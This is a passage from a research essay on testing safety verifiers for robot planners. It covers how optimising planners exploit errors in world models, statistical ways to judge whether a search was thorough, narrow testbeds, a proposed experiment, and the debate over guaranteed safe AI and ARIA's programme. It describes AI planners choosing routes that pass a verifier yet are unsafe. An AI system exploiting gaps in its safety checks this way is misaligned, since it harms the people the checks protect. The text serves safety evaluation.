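Gradient planners are a useful addition, but a verifier that returns only pass or fail gives them no gradient to use. If the verifier also computes a margin, such as the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle, the planner can use the margin's gradient to search for plans that barely pass.

The plans a search starts from can matter more than how long it runs. On PushT with DINO-WM, Jia and colleagues replaced 100 of the 300 samples in CEM's first round with pieces of recorded demonstrations. Success rose from 62 to 80 of 96 episodes with no increase in budget, while a search with four times the budget reached only 70. Starting from demonstrations tests whether the search is weak, but it may also keep the planner in regions where the model is accurate. To look for exploits, a tester should start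 some runs at increasing distances from planted flaws and record the greatest distance from which the planner still reaches one.

The tester can search a small plan space exhaustively. A robot with four possible moves has about a million ten-step plans, and a computer can score them all. The tester then executes only the best-scoring certified plan on each task, and the share of these plans that are unsafe is the exact limit of the best-of-n curve on those tasks. With twenty steps there are about a trillion plans, so exhaustive search is mainly useful for calibrating other planners on small problems.

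An attack on an image classifier changes an image, within a set limit on the size of the change, to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers have a standard check for whether an attack works, which is to remove the limit. The attack could then replace the image completely, so it should always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is broken, and its failure under a tight limit is no evidence that the classifier is robust.

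The closest equivalent for a planner is to enlarge a planted flaw until almost every short route crosses it. The exploitation rate should then approach 100%. If it doesn't, the tester should look for a fault in the planner or in how exploits are counted before interpreting any flat curve.

Removing the verifier is a milder version of this check. The share of all plans that are unsafe should rise, because the planner can now choose shortcuts that the model predicts to be dangerous. In Younger's experiments, nearly all violations came shortly after plans that had failed the learned safety check. If the share doesn't rise, either the tasks have no dangerous shortcuts or the search can't find them, and a flat curve with the verifier in place can't be credited to the verifier. If it does rise, the search can find ordinary hazards, but unsafe plans that the verifier wrongly accepts may be thousands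 of times rarer.

### Estimating what the search hasn't seen

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, which is running a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. The share of the program's code that these inputs reach often stops growing, and *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work that traces these plateaus to obstacles called fuzz blockers. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like a biologist's search for new species, where each path through the program is a species and each input is a sampled animal.

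The framework uses the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates the chance that the next sample is a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of samples. If species i has probability pᵢ, the chance that sample n + 1 is a new species averages Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of species seen exactly once in n samples is Σ n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing this by n gives almost the same sum, so the number of species seen once indicates how much remains unseen. In an example in *STADS*, the estimate fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours of fuzzing to 0.8 in a million after a day.

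Lee and Böhme (2025) explain in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that the chance of triggering an undiscovered bug is at most the chance of seeing any new behaviour, because an input that triggers such a bug causes new behaviour. Testers can use this bound even if they have never seen a crash.

For a planner, the species could be types of route, defined by the aisles and doorways a plan uses in the world model. The tester can count these for millions of plans without executing any. If a million independently drawn plans include 40 route types seen only once, the next plan has about a 0.004% chance of using a new type. But if the model is missing a wall in a busy aisle, the planner has already drawn the affected route type thousands of times, so the exploit wouldn't appear as a new species. The tester can find such an exploit only by executing plans, and for executed plans the rule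 of three gives a simpler limit.

The estimator also becomes unreliable when one sample contains many species. Lee and Böhme give an example in which 99 runs of a program have reached four pieces of code exactly once, for an estimate of 0.04. The next run enters a rarely visited branch and adds more than a thousand such pieces, which raises the estimate to 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once, which gives 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who counts every location that a plan visits should use the corrected version, because one trip into an unfamiliar room can add hundreds of locations.

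### Whether the search ran long enough

When a tester treats search as survival time, tasks with no exploit correspond to patients who are cured or immune, and a level stretch at the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve may show their share of all tasks. This inference is safe only if follow-up was sufficient. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) defines follow-up as sufficient when the longest possible observation time exceeds the longest possible time to the event among people who aren't immune.

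A planner that draws independently can never strictly meet this condition, because an exploit can always appear one draw later. A practical version requires only that the chance of a later event be negligible. People often judge this by looking for a long plateau, but *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that this can overestimate the cured share. For a planner, that would mean counting vulnerable tasks as free of exploits.

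Formal tests exist, but *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* (2021) called them "still in a very undeveloped state". In later simulations, a well-known test by Maller and Zhou was wrong much more often than its nominal error rate, especially when follow-up was long. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) instead fits a model that includes a cured share and compares that share with the final height of the Kaplan–Meier curve. If the curve ends clearly above the fitted share, more events are probably still to come.

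In the earlier example, half the tasks have no exploit and the rest have p = 0.0002. After 10,000 draws, 57% of tasks are still unexploited. A correct model fitted to enough data would put the exploit-free share near 50%, and the seven-point gap would show that the search should continue. After 100,000 draws, the gap is practically zero. But if a few vulnerable tasks have a much smaller p than the model allows, the estimated exploit-free share will include them, and the gap will close too early.

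*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) recommends first asking experts whether a true cure is plausible, then checking whether events become less frequent before the curve levels off. The false plateau at the start of this section fails the second test. Its curve never showed an exploit, so it contains no slowdown from which to infer that the vulnerable tasks have run out.

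### Why adaptive search undermines both tools

Both Good–Turing and the follow-up tests work best when the chance of finding a particular exploit stays fixed during the search. CEM and fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs don't meet this condition. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for fixed sampling systematically underestimate the remaining risk in adaptive fuzzing, because the chance of discovering a specific error grows as the fuzzer learns. Someone who stops when the estimate looks acceptable may therefore stop orders of magnitude too early. This doesn't conflict with Lee and Böhme's finding that Good–Turing overestimates the risk, because their analysis assumes fixed sampling.

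One proposed remedy is to wait until the number of species seen once falls to the number seen twice, on the theory that feedback helps little by then. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test this by comparing adaptive fuzzers with purely random ones and by using artificial programs whose reachable code they know. They have published the plan but no results.

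CEM can also learn in the wrong direction. In the earlier one-number illustration, CEM stalls about three standard deviations above the starting average. Suppose exploits begin at four standard deviations:

| Plans scored | Chance that independent draws include an exploit | Chance that one CEM run includes an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 1% |
| 9,000 | 25% | about 1% |
| 100,000 | 96% | about 1% |

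CEM either finds an exploit in its first round of 300 candidates or almost never finds one. A survival curve over many such tasks would drop by one point and then stay level, however long the search ran, so the follow-up would look more than sufficient. The Good–Turing estimate would be just as misleading, because the later samples are nearly identical. New species stop appearing while the number of samples keeps growing, so the estimate falls towards zero.

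Restarting the planner avoids much of this. If each CEM run starts from the same distribution with a new random seed, the runs are independent even though the samples within a run aren't. The tester can then count runs instead of plans and apply either tool to the results. In the illustration, 300 restarts would include an exploit more than 90% of the time. The conclusion applies to further restarts of the same planner, but not to a planner that searches differently.

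### Closing in from both sides

Search gives a lower limit on the worst-case rate, the highest exploitation rate that any planner could reach on the same tasks, because a planner could choose any exploit that the search finds. No amount of unsuccessful search can prove that a stronger planner would also fail. A sound bound that covers the real environment gives an upper limit. The closer the two limits are, the less a stronger planner could change the result.

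A hypothetical image classifier illustrates the same reasoning. An attack makes the classifier give a wrong answer on 380 of 1,000 images, and a verifier proves that no permitted change can do so on 590 others. The attacked accuracy is then 62% and the certified accuracy is 59%. Only 30 images remain undecided, so even a perfect attack could succeed on at most 41%. If a weaker attack had succeeded on only 150 images, a perfect attack could succeed on anywhere from 15% to 41%, even if the weaker attack had long since stopped improving.

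Fuzzing has a similar pair of bounds. The code a fuzzer has already reached gives a lower bound on how much is reachable, and static analysis can give an upper bound. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that no method can decide in general whether a given piece of code is reachable, so a gap between the two bounds will often remain.

To find the lower limit, the tester can replace the planner under test with an adversary that has access to the ground truth and searches for the certified plan most likely to fail. This is valid because the worst case covers every possible planner. Suppose the adversary submits one such plan for each of 1,000 tasks, the tester executes each plan once with fresh random outcomes, and 16 fail. The 95% lower limit on the worst-case rate is then 1.0%. If a sound bound of 2% covers every certified plan, the worst case lies between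 1.0% and 2%. With 190 failures in 10,000 tasks, the range would narrow to between 1.7% and 2%. If a planner's own rate had levelled off at 1.9%, it could then rise by at most 0.1 percentage points while the bound's assumptions held.

In the example of the 300 safe plans, the search found no exploit and there was no sound bound for the real warehouse. The worst-case rate could therefore have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

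## Plateaus caused by a narrow testbed

A planner's exploitation rate can also level off because the planner has already found everything it can exploit in the testbed. Suppose a tester runs the warehouse robot on 200 tasks, and on 30 of them the best-scoring certified routes cross the missing wall. Once n is large enough, best-of-n will choose such a route on all 30 tasks, and the exploitation rate will stay at 15% however strong the planner becomes. If the tester had drawn all 200 tasks from a part of the building that the map shows correctly, the rate would have stayed at zero.

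### Floors and ceilings

The plateau is at 15% because the planner has exploited every exploitable task, and these make up 15% of the test set. That share depends on how the tester chose the tasks. If 60 of the 200 tasks were exploitable, the plateau would be at 30% with the same planner, map and verifier.

Executing the unsafe plans again usually distinguishes a ceiling from a sound bound, even when the two look alike. A route through a real wall crashes every time. If a sound bound of 15% covered every certified plan, each plan would fail in at most 15% of executions, and the chance of ten crashes in ten repeats would be at most about six in a billion. In a deterministic simulator, a plan either always fails or never does, so a single unsafe plan disproves any such bound below 100%.

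A ceiling can also hide other flaws, because the planner returns only one plan per task. If every unsafe plan crosses the missing wall, the tester learns nothing about other errors on those 30 tasks. Correcting the map and running the planner again may reveal another flaw.

A plateau at zero, or floor, is harder to diagnose because there are no unsafe plans to examine. Two of the thirteen combinations that Tian and colleagues tested lost no problems, and those results don't show whether the model was accurate or the tasks were too easy. If the planner reliably chooses planted exploits and otherwise returns only safe plans, weak search is a less likely explanation, and the tester should look at the tasks. Short tasks are a common cause. If every task ends after ten steps, a wall missing from the model twenty steps from the start can't cause a crash.

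### A missing rule that random tests overlook

Some of the most direct evidence on narrow tests concerns world models that a language model writes as code. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies these models in games, and *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) extends the work to simulated physical systems. Both are single-author preprints that do not appear to have been peer reviewed. In both, a model counts as "verified" if it correctly reproduces every step in a sample of random play-throughs, which does not prove the model correct.

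Such a check can miss a rule that rarely matters in random play. If the rule comes up in a share r of random play-throughs, and the check uses N independent ones, the chance that none of them involves the rule is:

(1 − r)^N

This formula is exact. It equals one minus the rare-exploit curve, with random tests in place of the planner's draws. For r = 0.0024, the check misses the rule 79% of the time with N = 100 and 9% of the time with N = 1,000. Getting the miss rate below 5% takes about 1,250 play-throughs. Aguilar Martín also tested the formula by running 300 checks of 40 runs each on a model with a missing wall. The model passed 66.7% of the checks, compared with a predicted 66.2%.

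The game study uses a chess-like game on a 5×5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals survive 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about half of the games between competent planners but only 2.5% of random games, so a check on 40 random games would miss it about 36% of the time.

To measure how much missing the rule hurts a planner, Aguilar Martín wrote a model that lacked it and was otherwise correct. Such a model has perfect accuracy on any sample in which the rule never comes up. A planner using it won 40.4% of 2,400 games against a planner with the full rules, counting draws as half a win. When both planners had the full rules, the win rate was 49.5%. The language model also wrote 20 programs from incomplete rules. Nine of them passed the check, and planners using those nine did worse,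 winning 34.5% of their games.

The faulty model was still over 98% accurate on the positions its planner visited. A tester who averaged accuracy over all positions would barely notice the missing rule, because it applies only at the end of long games.

Someone who tested a narrower set of games might well have wrongly concluded that random checks are enough. In a larger version of tic-tac-toe, the chess-like game without the extra rule, and the board game Trike, programs that passed the random check made almost no errors in the positions their planners visited. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked a passing program on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play.

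Adding arbitrary rules didn't help much either. Of five rules tried in Connect Four, the three that strongly affected play decided 12% to 38% of random games, so even a small check would find them. The chess-like game was a better testbed because random and competent players end up in different positions. Competent planners reached the 100-move limit in 43% of games, compared with 3% for random players.

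### When the planner leaves the tested region

In the physical simulations, a cart moves along a track with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right. A wall blocks the way to the large reward, but the world model omits it. The planner uses best-of-n and replans after every step. Aguilar Martín tried seven positions for the wall, and the share of random runs that touched it fell from 32% at the nearest position to 0.24% at the farthest.

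At every wall position, the planner drove into the wall in all 20 episodes and stayed there. It earned between almost nothing and 0.94 points, while the same planner with a correct model turned left and averaged 17.77. Moving the wall farther away made the flaw over a hundred times rarer in random runs, but the planner still failed every time. A check of 40 random runs would almost never miss the nearest wall but would miss the farthest one 91% of the time.

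Random runs can support a stronger claim about models whose predictions change gradually from one state to the next. If such a model were badly wrong at one point, it would also be wrong nearby, where a test run might reveal the error. For models that change slowly enough, the 40 runs could rule out an error as large as the one from the missing wall in the region the runs covered well. But only 1.9% of the planner's queries fell in that region. The argument doesn't apply to the wall, because the cart's speed drops abruptly to zero on contact.

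The way a planner samples plans can also make a testbed look free of flaws. When the planner sampled each action independently, the actions mostly cancelled out, and no plan reached a distant reward. Models with and without the wall then ranked the plans in the same order. Aguilar Martín fixed this by holding each action for several steps and adding a few plans that never changed direction.

The effect can be large. For example, a robot might move one metre left or right at each of 100 steps, with a missing wall 60 metres to the right. If it chooses each direction independently at random, it reaches the gap in fewer than one plan in a billion. If it holds each choice for 20 steps, it reaches the gap in 22% of plans. A tester who used only independent steps would report a floor at zero, even though every task contained the flaw.

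CEM also did little damage on these testbeds. In the one configuration Aguilar Martín tested, it seldom simulated plans that crossed the missing boundary, and its losses were too small to distinguish from zero. Testing several kinds of planner on the same tasks would show that the tasks contain something to exploit.

### Adding the planner's own runs to the test

Beacon, a game Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, provides the most extreme example of testing the wrong part of a game. Each of the two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1, which determines their only safe move at each turn. Any other move loses immediately. After eight safe moves each, the players guess each other's type, which a correct model can infer from the moves so far. When both players move at random, they reach this point in only one of every 65,536 games on average.

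Aguilar Martín gave one player a model that inferred the opponent's type correctly until the final round and then reversed the inference. In 2,000 random games, none of the 8,156 checks of these inferences failed. The player with the faulty model then lost all 1,200 games against a player with the correct one, whereas two players with correct models always drew. Replacing one of the random games with a game between competent planners exposed the fault, as 4 of 8,190 checks then failed. One game was enough because competent players always reach the final round.

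In less contrived cases, a tester would need many more planner runs. Suppose a share λ of N test runs comes from a reference planner, the model is fixed before the test, and the check detects every error encountered in those runs. Aguilar Martín shows that if the model passes, the reference planner encounters an error in at most about 3/(λN) of its runs, with 95% confidence. With 2,000 runs, half of them from the planner, the limit is 0.3%. This bound is the rule of three applied to the reference planner's runs, so it gives little information about a stronger planner that explores other parts of the model.

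The reference planner's model also matters. In Beacon, the competent players used the correct model. The same method would probably have failed with the cart, because the planner with the correct model turned left and never touched the wall in 20 episodes. The tester should therefore also run the planner with the model under test and execute its plans in the ground truth, as measuring the exploitation rate requires. Runs with a correct model are still useful, because a faulty model can cause its planner to avoid some of the model's errors.

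### A ground truth with the same errors

Even a broad set of tasks can't reveal exploitation if the ground truth repeats the model's mistakes. If the tester builds the simulator from the same map that the robot uses, a wall missing from the map will also be missing from the simulator. The robot will drive through the place where the wall should be, the simulator will record no collision, and the measured exploitation rate will be zero at every planner strength.

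Partial overlap is harder to notice. Suppose the planner's true rate levels off at 20%, but the simulator repeats nine tenths of the errors behind the unsafe plans. The measured plateau is then 2%. If the repeated errors are as easy to exploit as the others, the measured curve has the same shape as the true one at a tenth of the height, so fitting a curve can't reveal the problem.

A few trials in the real warehouse could expose the simulator's errors. In this example, about 18% of the plans it judged safe are unsafe. Running 20 plans that it judged safe, with padding on the robot and nobody nearby, would cause at least one crash about 98% of the time.

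Wang and colleagues point out that evidence from a model-based evaluator depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system it judges, and on whether its simulated conditions cover those of actual use. They list shared data and shared internal representations as reasons the two might fail in the same way. They also distinguish physics simulators, which may state when they are valid, from learned simulators, which depend on their training data. A tester could therefore base the ground truth on a new survey of the building or on another team's physics simulator. In the Wall experiments by Tian and colleagues, a learned simulator trained on the same wrong position labels might well have approved the failing plans.

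A ground truth can also omit the quantity that matters. Aguilar Martín asked a language model to write a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square, but left that rule out of the instructions. The program got every move right in the random check, but its output for what each player could see was right only 2% of the time. More games would not have helped, because the check never used that part of the program.

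### Breadth as a second axis

A tester can check whether a plateau depends on the testbed by varying the testbed's breadth as well as the planner's strength. In an invented example, a narrow testbed has 500 tasks, and on 20 of them each draw has a 1% chance of being an exploit that crosses a wall missing from the map. A wide testbed also has 500 tasks, including the same 20. On another 100 of its tasks, the map shows a steep ramp as flat floor, and each draw has a 0.002% chance of being an exploit that tips the robot over. On both testbeds, exploits outscore other plans and every task yields a certified plan.

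| Exploitation rate (invented) | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing walls only | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Missing walls and unmarked ramps | 4.4% | 21.3% |

A tester who increased only the search budget would see the rate stay at 4% and might attribute that to the verifier. Adding the ramps at n = 1,000 would raise the rate by less than half a percentage point, which is too little to detect reliably with 500 tasks. The problem becomes clear only when the strong planner runs on the wide testbed. If a sound bound of 5% had covered both testbeds, the rate in the last cell could not have been much above 5%.

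The curve can also be flat on the wide testbed, but at a different level. If the rate there were 8% at both budgets, the tester would know that the 4% had reflected the narrow testbed's mix of tasks, and that 4% was not an upper bound for both testbeds.

Breadth should be measured by the number of warehouses, because tasks in one warehouse share the same map errors. If a kind of flaw occurs in a share q of warehouses, a random sample of k warehouses misses it with probability (1 − q)^k. A sample of ten warehouses therefore has about a 60% chance of missing a flaw that occurs in 5% of warehouses, however many tasks the tester runs in them. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 warehouses.

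The average exploitation rate is a poor measure of what a tester learns by adding warehouses. If the tester repeatedly picks k of the available warehouses at random, with equal numbers of tasks in each, the expected average rate is the same for every k. As the tester adds warehouses, the number of different flaws the planner exploits can rise but not fall, and the same is true of the highest exploitation rate in any one warehouse. Either would be more useful to plot against the number of warehouses.

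The tester should also keep some whole warehouses out of development. Engineers will correct the errors they find in the test warehouses, so the rate there will fall even if the same kinds of error remain elsewhere. Aguilar Martín measured a mild version of this effect. Of 650 programs that perfectly reproduced the runs used to write them, 40 failed on a new sample of the same size, nearly all because the new runs reached a boundary that the program had left out or got wrong.

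Testing on new runs of the same kind can still miss errors. Four pendulum programs correctly included a stop on one side but wrongly added another on the opposite side. Three passed both a new check of 40 runs and a further evaluation of 100, because no run reached the false stop. A comparison on a grid of states and actions revealed the error in all four. Similarly, a held-out warehouse with a different shape or different traffic is a better test than more tasks from the same warehouse.

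A single adjustable feature makes it easy to plant flaws of different rarity. In the cart experiments this feature was the position of the wall, and in the game study it was the move limit. The extra rule decided 34% of random games with a limit of 25 moves, but 0.7% with a limit of 140. The tester also needs to check that each flaw matters to a competent planner, since many rare flaws are harmless.

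Different kinds of flaw in one task can interfere with each other. In another of Aguilar Martín's simulations, the model omitted two sticky patches that stop a moving object. In some layouts, runs that got stuck on the near patch rarely reached the far one. In another layout, a run that touched one patch was more likely to touch the other. Multiplying the chances of missing each flaw therefore gives the wrong chance of missing both. Some tasks should contain only one planted flaw, so that an easy exploit doesn't hide a harder one.

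Longer tasks give the planner more opportunities to exploit the model, but they make random testing less informative. When Beacon requires four safe moves from each player, 2,000 random games almost always expose the fault. The chance of missing it rises to 61% with six moves and 97% with eight. Long tasks therefore need test runs generated by a planner.

### Flaws nobody thought to include

A testbed can't reveal a flaw that none of its tasks involves, however many tasks it has. Aguilar Martín proves a simple form of this for missing rules. If no sampled game involves the rule, models with and without it give identical outputs on every sampled input, so no score based on those outputs can favour the correct model. The same reasoning applies to exploitation curves. If two maps differ only in how they treat wet floors, and every test floor is dry, the curves will be the same at every planner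 strength, even though a robot using one of the maps may skid into the shelves whenever it rains.

Sampling real warehouses at random is better than using a designer's list, because real warehouses contain flaws nobody has thought of. If a planner exploits nothing in 59 randomly chosen warehouses, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the same test would find an exploit in at most about 5% of the warehouses in that population. This bound doesn't cover stronger planners, hazards the ground truth doesn't record, or kinds of warehouse outside the population.

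## An experiment to separate the explanations, and what its results would say about guaranteed safe AI

If the planner is weak and the tasks contain few flaws, changing only the search or only the testbed may leave the exploitation rate flat, and the tester may wrongly credit the verifier. A factorial experiment avoids this by running every combination of settings. The design below is a proposal with illustrative numbers, and no published study appears to have carried it out.

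### Planners, verifiers and testbeds

A simulated warehouse suits the experiment because the tester knows where every wall is. The planner scores routes on an ordinary map that omits some walls. The verifier under test checks routes against a cautious map, which marks every unsurveyed area as possibly blocked, and its builders claim that each certified route has at most a 1% chance of causing a collision. A weakened verifier checks the planner's own map instead, so its proofs are correct for a map that is missing walls. Some runs have no verifier, and in these the tester measures the share of all plans that are unsafe.

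| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Planner | Best-of-n; CEM with random restarts; a gradient planner |
| Plans scored per task | 100; 1,000; 10,000; 100,000; 1,000,000 |
| Verifier | Cautious map; planner's map; none |
| Testbed | Narrow (short tasks in similar warehouses); wide (many kinds of warehouse, flaw and task length) |

These settings give 90 combinations. The tester also executes random plans with each verifier on each testbed, to show the rate before any selection.

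On a separate set of tasks, the tester removes walls from the planner's map so that one route in 100, one in 10,000 or one in a million crosses a missing wall. The weakened verifier accepts these routes, so its results show how rare a flaw each planner can find at each budget. The verifier under test should reject all these routes. Its builders must not know where the tester removed walls, or they could adjust the cautious map to match.

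A planner that stops at the first certified plan is another useful control. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to fully satisfy its safety specification, to relieve the pressure to keep optimizing. On any one task, this planner returns a random certified plan however large its search budget, so it exploits the model as often as random certified plans do. If an ordinary planner's exploitation rate rises on the same tasks while the first-plan planner's rate stays level, selection caused the rise.

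### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the verifier under test produces a low, flat curve on the narrow testbed. Each explanation predicts a different pattern when the tester changes one of the settings:

| What keeps the rate low | Stronger or different search | Weakened verifier | Wider testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound bound | Rate stays within the bound | Rate climbs as search grows | Rate stays within the bound |
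| Weak search | Rate climbs once a planner finds exploits | Planners still miss the rarer planted flaws | Little change, unless the new flaws are easy to find |
| A narrow testbed | No change | Planners find the planted flaws, but the rate on unaltered tasks hardly moves | Rate climbs for strong planners |
| A verifier that accepts almost nothing | Too few certified plans to tell | Many more certified plans | Still very few certified plans |

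Weakening the verifier gives the most direct evidence of the verifier's effect, because the planner, its map and the tasks stay the same. Suppose that when the planner scores 1,000,000 plans, 12% of certified plans are unsafe with the weakened verifier and 0.4% with the cautious map, on tasks where both certified a plan. The cautious map then prevents about 97% of the exploitation that this planner can achieve. The bound could still be false, because a different planner might find a gap that this one missed.

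### Sample sizes and decisions to make in advance

By the rule of three, 300 certified plans without a failure give an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate with 95% confidence, and 3,000 give an upper limit of 0.1%. For a claimed bound of 1%, 300 plans are enough for a pilot, but a single failure would push the upper limit above the bound. With 3,000 plans, the upper limit would be about 0.8% even after 15 failures.

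Comparing the rates at two budgets takes more data than putting an upper bound on one rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the tester needs about 2,300 certified plans at each budget, and for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, about 23,500. With 3,000 plans at each budget and both rates near 1%, the difference is uncertain by about half a percentage point either way, so the tester shouldn't call a curve flat to any finer tolerance.

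If the verifier certifies a plan on 60% of tasks, 3,000 certified plans require 5,000 tasks per testbed. In the wide testbed, these could come from 500 warehouses with ten tasks each. Plans in the same warehouse share map errors. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 3,000 plans would provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. A clean result would then give an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate.

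The whole experiment would score about 100 billion plans, 90% of them at the largest budget. This is feasible with a simple map, but a learned world model that scored 10,000 plans a second would take about 116 days. With such a model, the tester could run the largest budget on fewer tasks and accept a weaker limit at that budget.

Before the first run, the tester should write down what counts as unsafe, what the robot does when it has no certified plan, how small a change counts as flat, and a minimum acceptance rate, such as a certified plan on at least 10% of tasks. The tester should fit curves only to budgets of up to 10,000 scored plans and record the curves' predictions before running the two larger budgets. With 90 combinations, a few differences will look significant by chance, so the tester should name one main comparison in advance. For all 90 upper limits to hold at once with 95%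 confidence, the limit on each rate from 3,000 clean plans rises from 0.1% to 0.25%.

Dividing the work between people who disagree would also help. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI could build the cautious map and the verifier, and specify which warehouses the guarantee covers. Critics could then design the wide testbed within that scope and choose the planted flaws.

### Whether tests or proofs can support a guarantee

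Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give a rigorous guarantee, because testers may miss a serious failure. Someone could even give a model a fault that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. They also point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. That example fits the exploitation curve well, since the release greatly increased the number of people searching for a weakness.

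One of their examples shows how weak a test-based limit can be. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would cover a million miles without a failure 37% of the time, and the 95% upper limit is about three failures per million miles. They add that their conclusion may stop holding if human drivers start driving more aggressively around such cars.

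Their alternative is a conservative world model combined with a proof. They compare it to bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models, but engineers lowered the failure rate mainly with estimated loads and safety margins, and nothing searches for a traffic pattern that would make a bridge collapse.

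Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, quotes and answers several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that any proof will concern only a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which put a rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none about the landing itself, or even about the software if a transistor failed. He also doubts that anyone can measure the starting state of the world in enough detail for a proof about physical events.

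Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software, and wants formal verification to remain one of several approaches. But he argues that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers put that effort into examining specific threats directly.

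Ammann accepts that every model is imperfect but replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model might include only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the claim is correct, a proof can rely on it without the exact temperature or the full starting state. This answers Dickson's point about initial conditions when a loose limit is enough to prove safety, but it doesn't show that such limits exist for the systems people care about. Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot whose designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but Ammann notes that the simplification has no certified error bound.

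The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can allow for everything that might happen and still permit useful plans. This is hard when the model includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check a plan against all of them. Suppose a warehouse worker can move at 2 metres per second in any direction, and the robot needs one second and half a metre to stop. To be sure of stopping before any contact, the robot must stay 2.5 metres away, so the verifier would reject every route that passes a worker in an aisle 3 metres wide. A model that assumed workers don't step in front of robots would permit these routes, but that assumption is sometimes false.

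Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate enough world models must be possible. This doesn't follow as directly as they suggest, because a planner can succeed with a poor model by correcting its course, as CEM did when it replanned on the Wall task. The planner also needs only one plan that works, whereas the verifier needs a model that exposes every harmful plan.

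Their more general reply, which Ammann repeats, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can inspect and test explicit assumptions. But writing down the assumption that a map is complete doesn't make it true, and a strong planner tends to choose the routes where the assumption fails.

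Dickson expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann answers that short guarantees can be useful, because the operator can verify the system again at the end of each period or switch to a safe mode. In one such design, an advanced controller runs only while a simpler backup could still return the system to safety, so the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead. This makes each proof easier, but the risk from model errors builds up over many periods unless new observations correct the model.

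Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a given machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that nobody has replaced the verified software, but they would not reveal a wall missing from its map.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical adviser, and Ammann is its programme director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", which check its outputs before they take effect.

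In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis published in May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing those aims. The first is that AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected, so it moved £18 million from training specialized models to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to expect general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The second is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027.

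The initial focus is cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme whose formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. In late 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. He also expected proof checkers to give AI systems feedback that is harder to exploit than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case rather than a sample. AI systems could still exploit a gap in the specification.

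Success with a firewall would be valuable, but it would settle little of the dispute about physical systems. A proof about software can describe the program itself, so the gap between model and reality is much smaller than in a warehouse, and Dickson already accepts that engineers can verify software. Dalrymple's reasons for the change of focus were the need for results sooner, faster feedback in information technology and the growing threat of cyberattacks, so the change isn't an admission that Dickson was right. The thesis still includes energy, transport and medical devices among later applications.

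The programme also includes run-time monitoring, which checks whether new observations fit the mathematical model and flags anomalies that could affect safety. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls such monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can detect when the model is wrong. But his objection does show that the whole system's safety then depends partly on the monitor.

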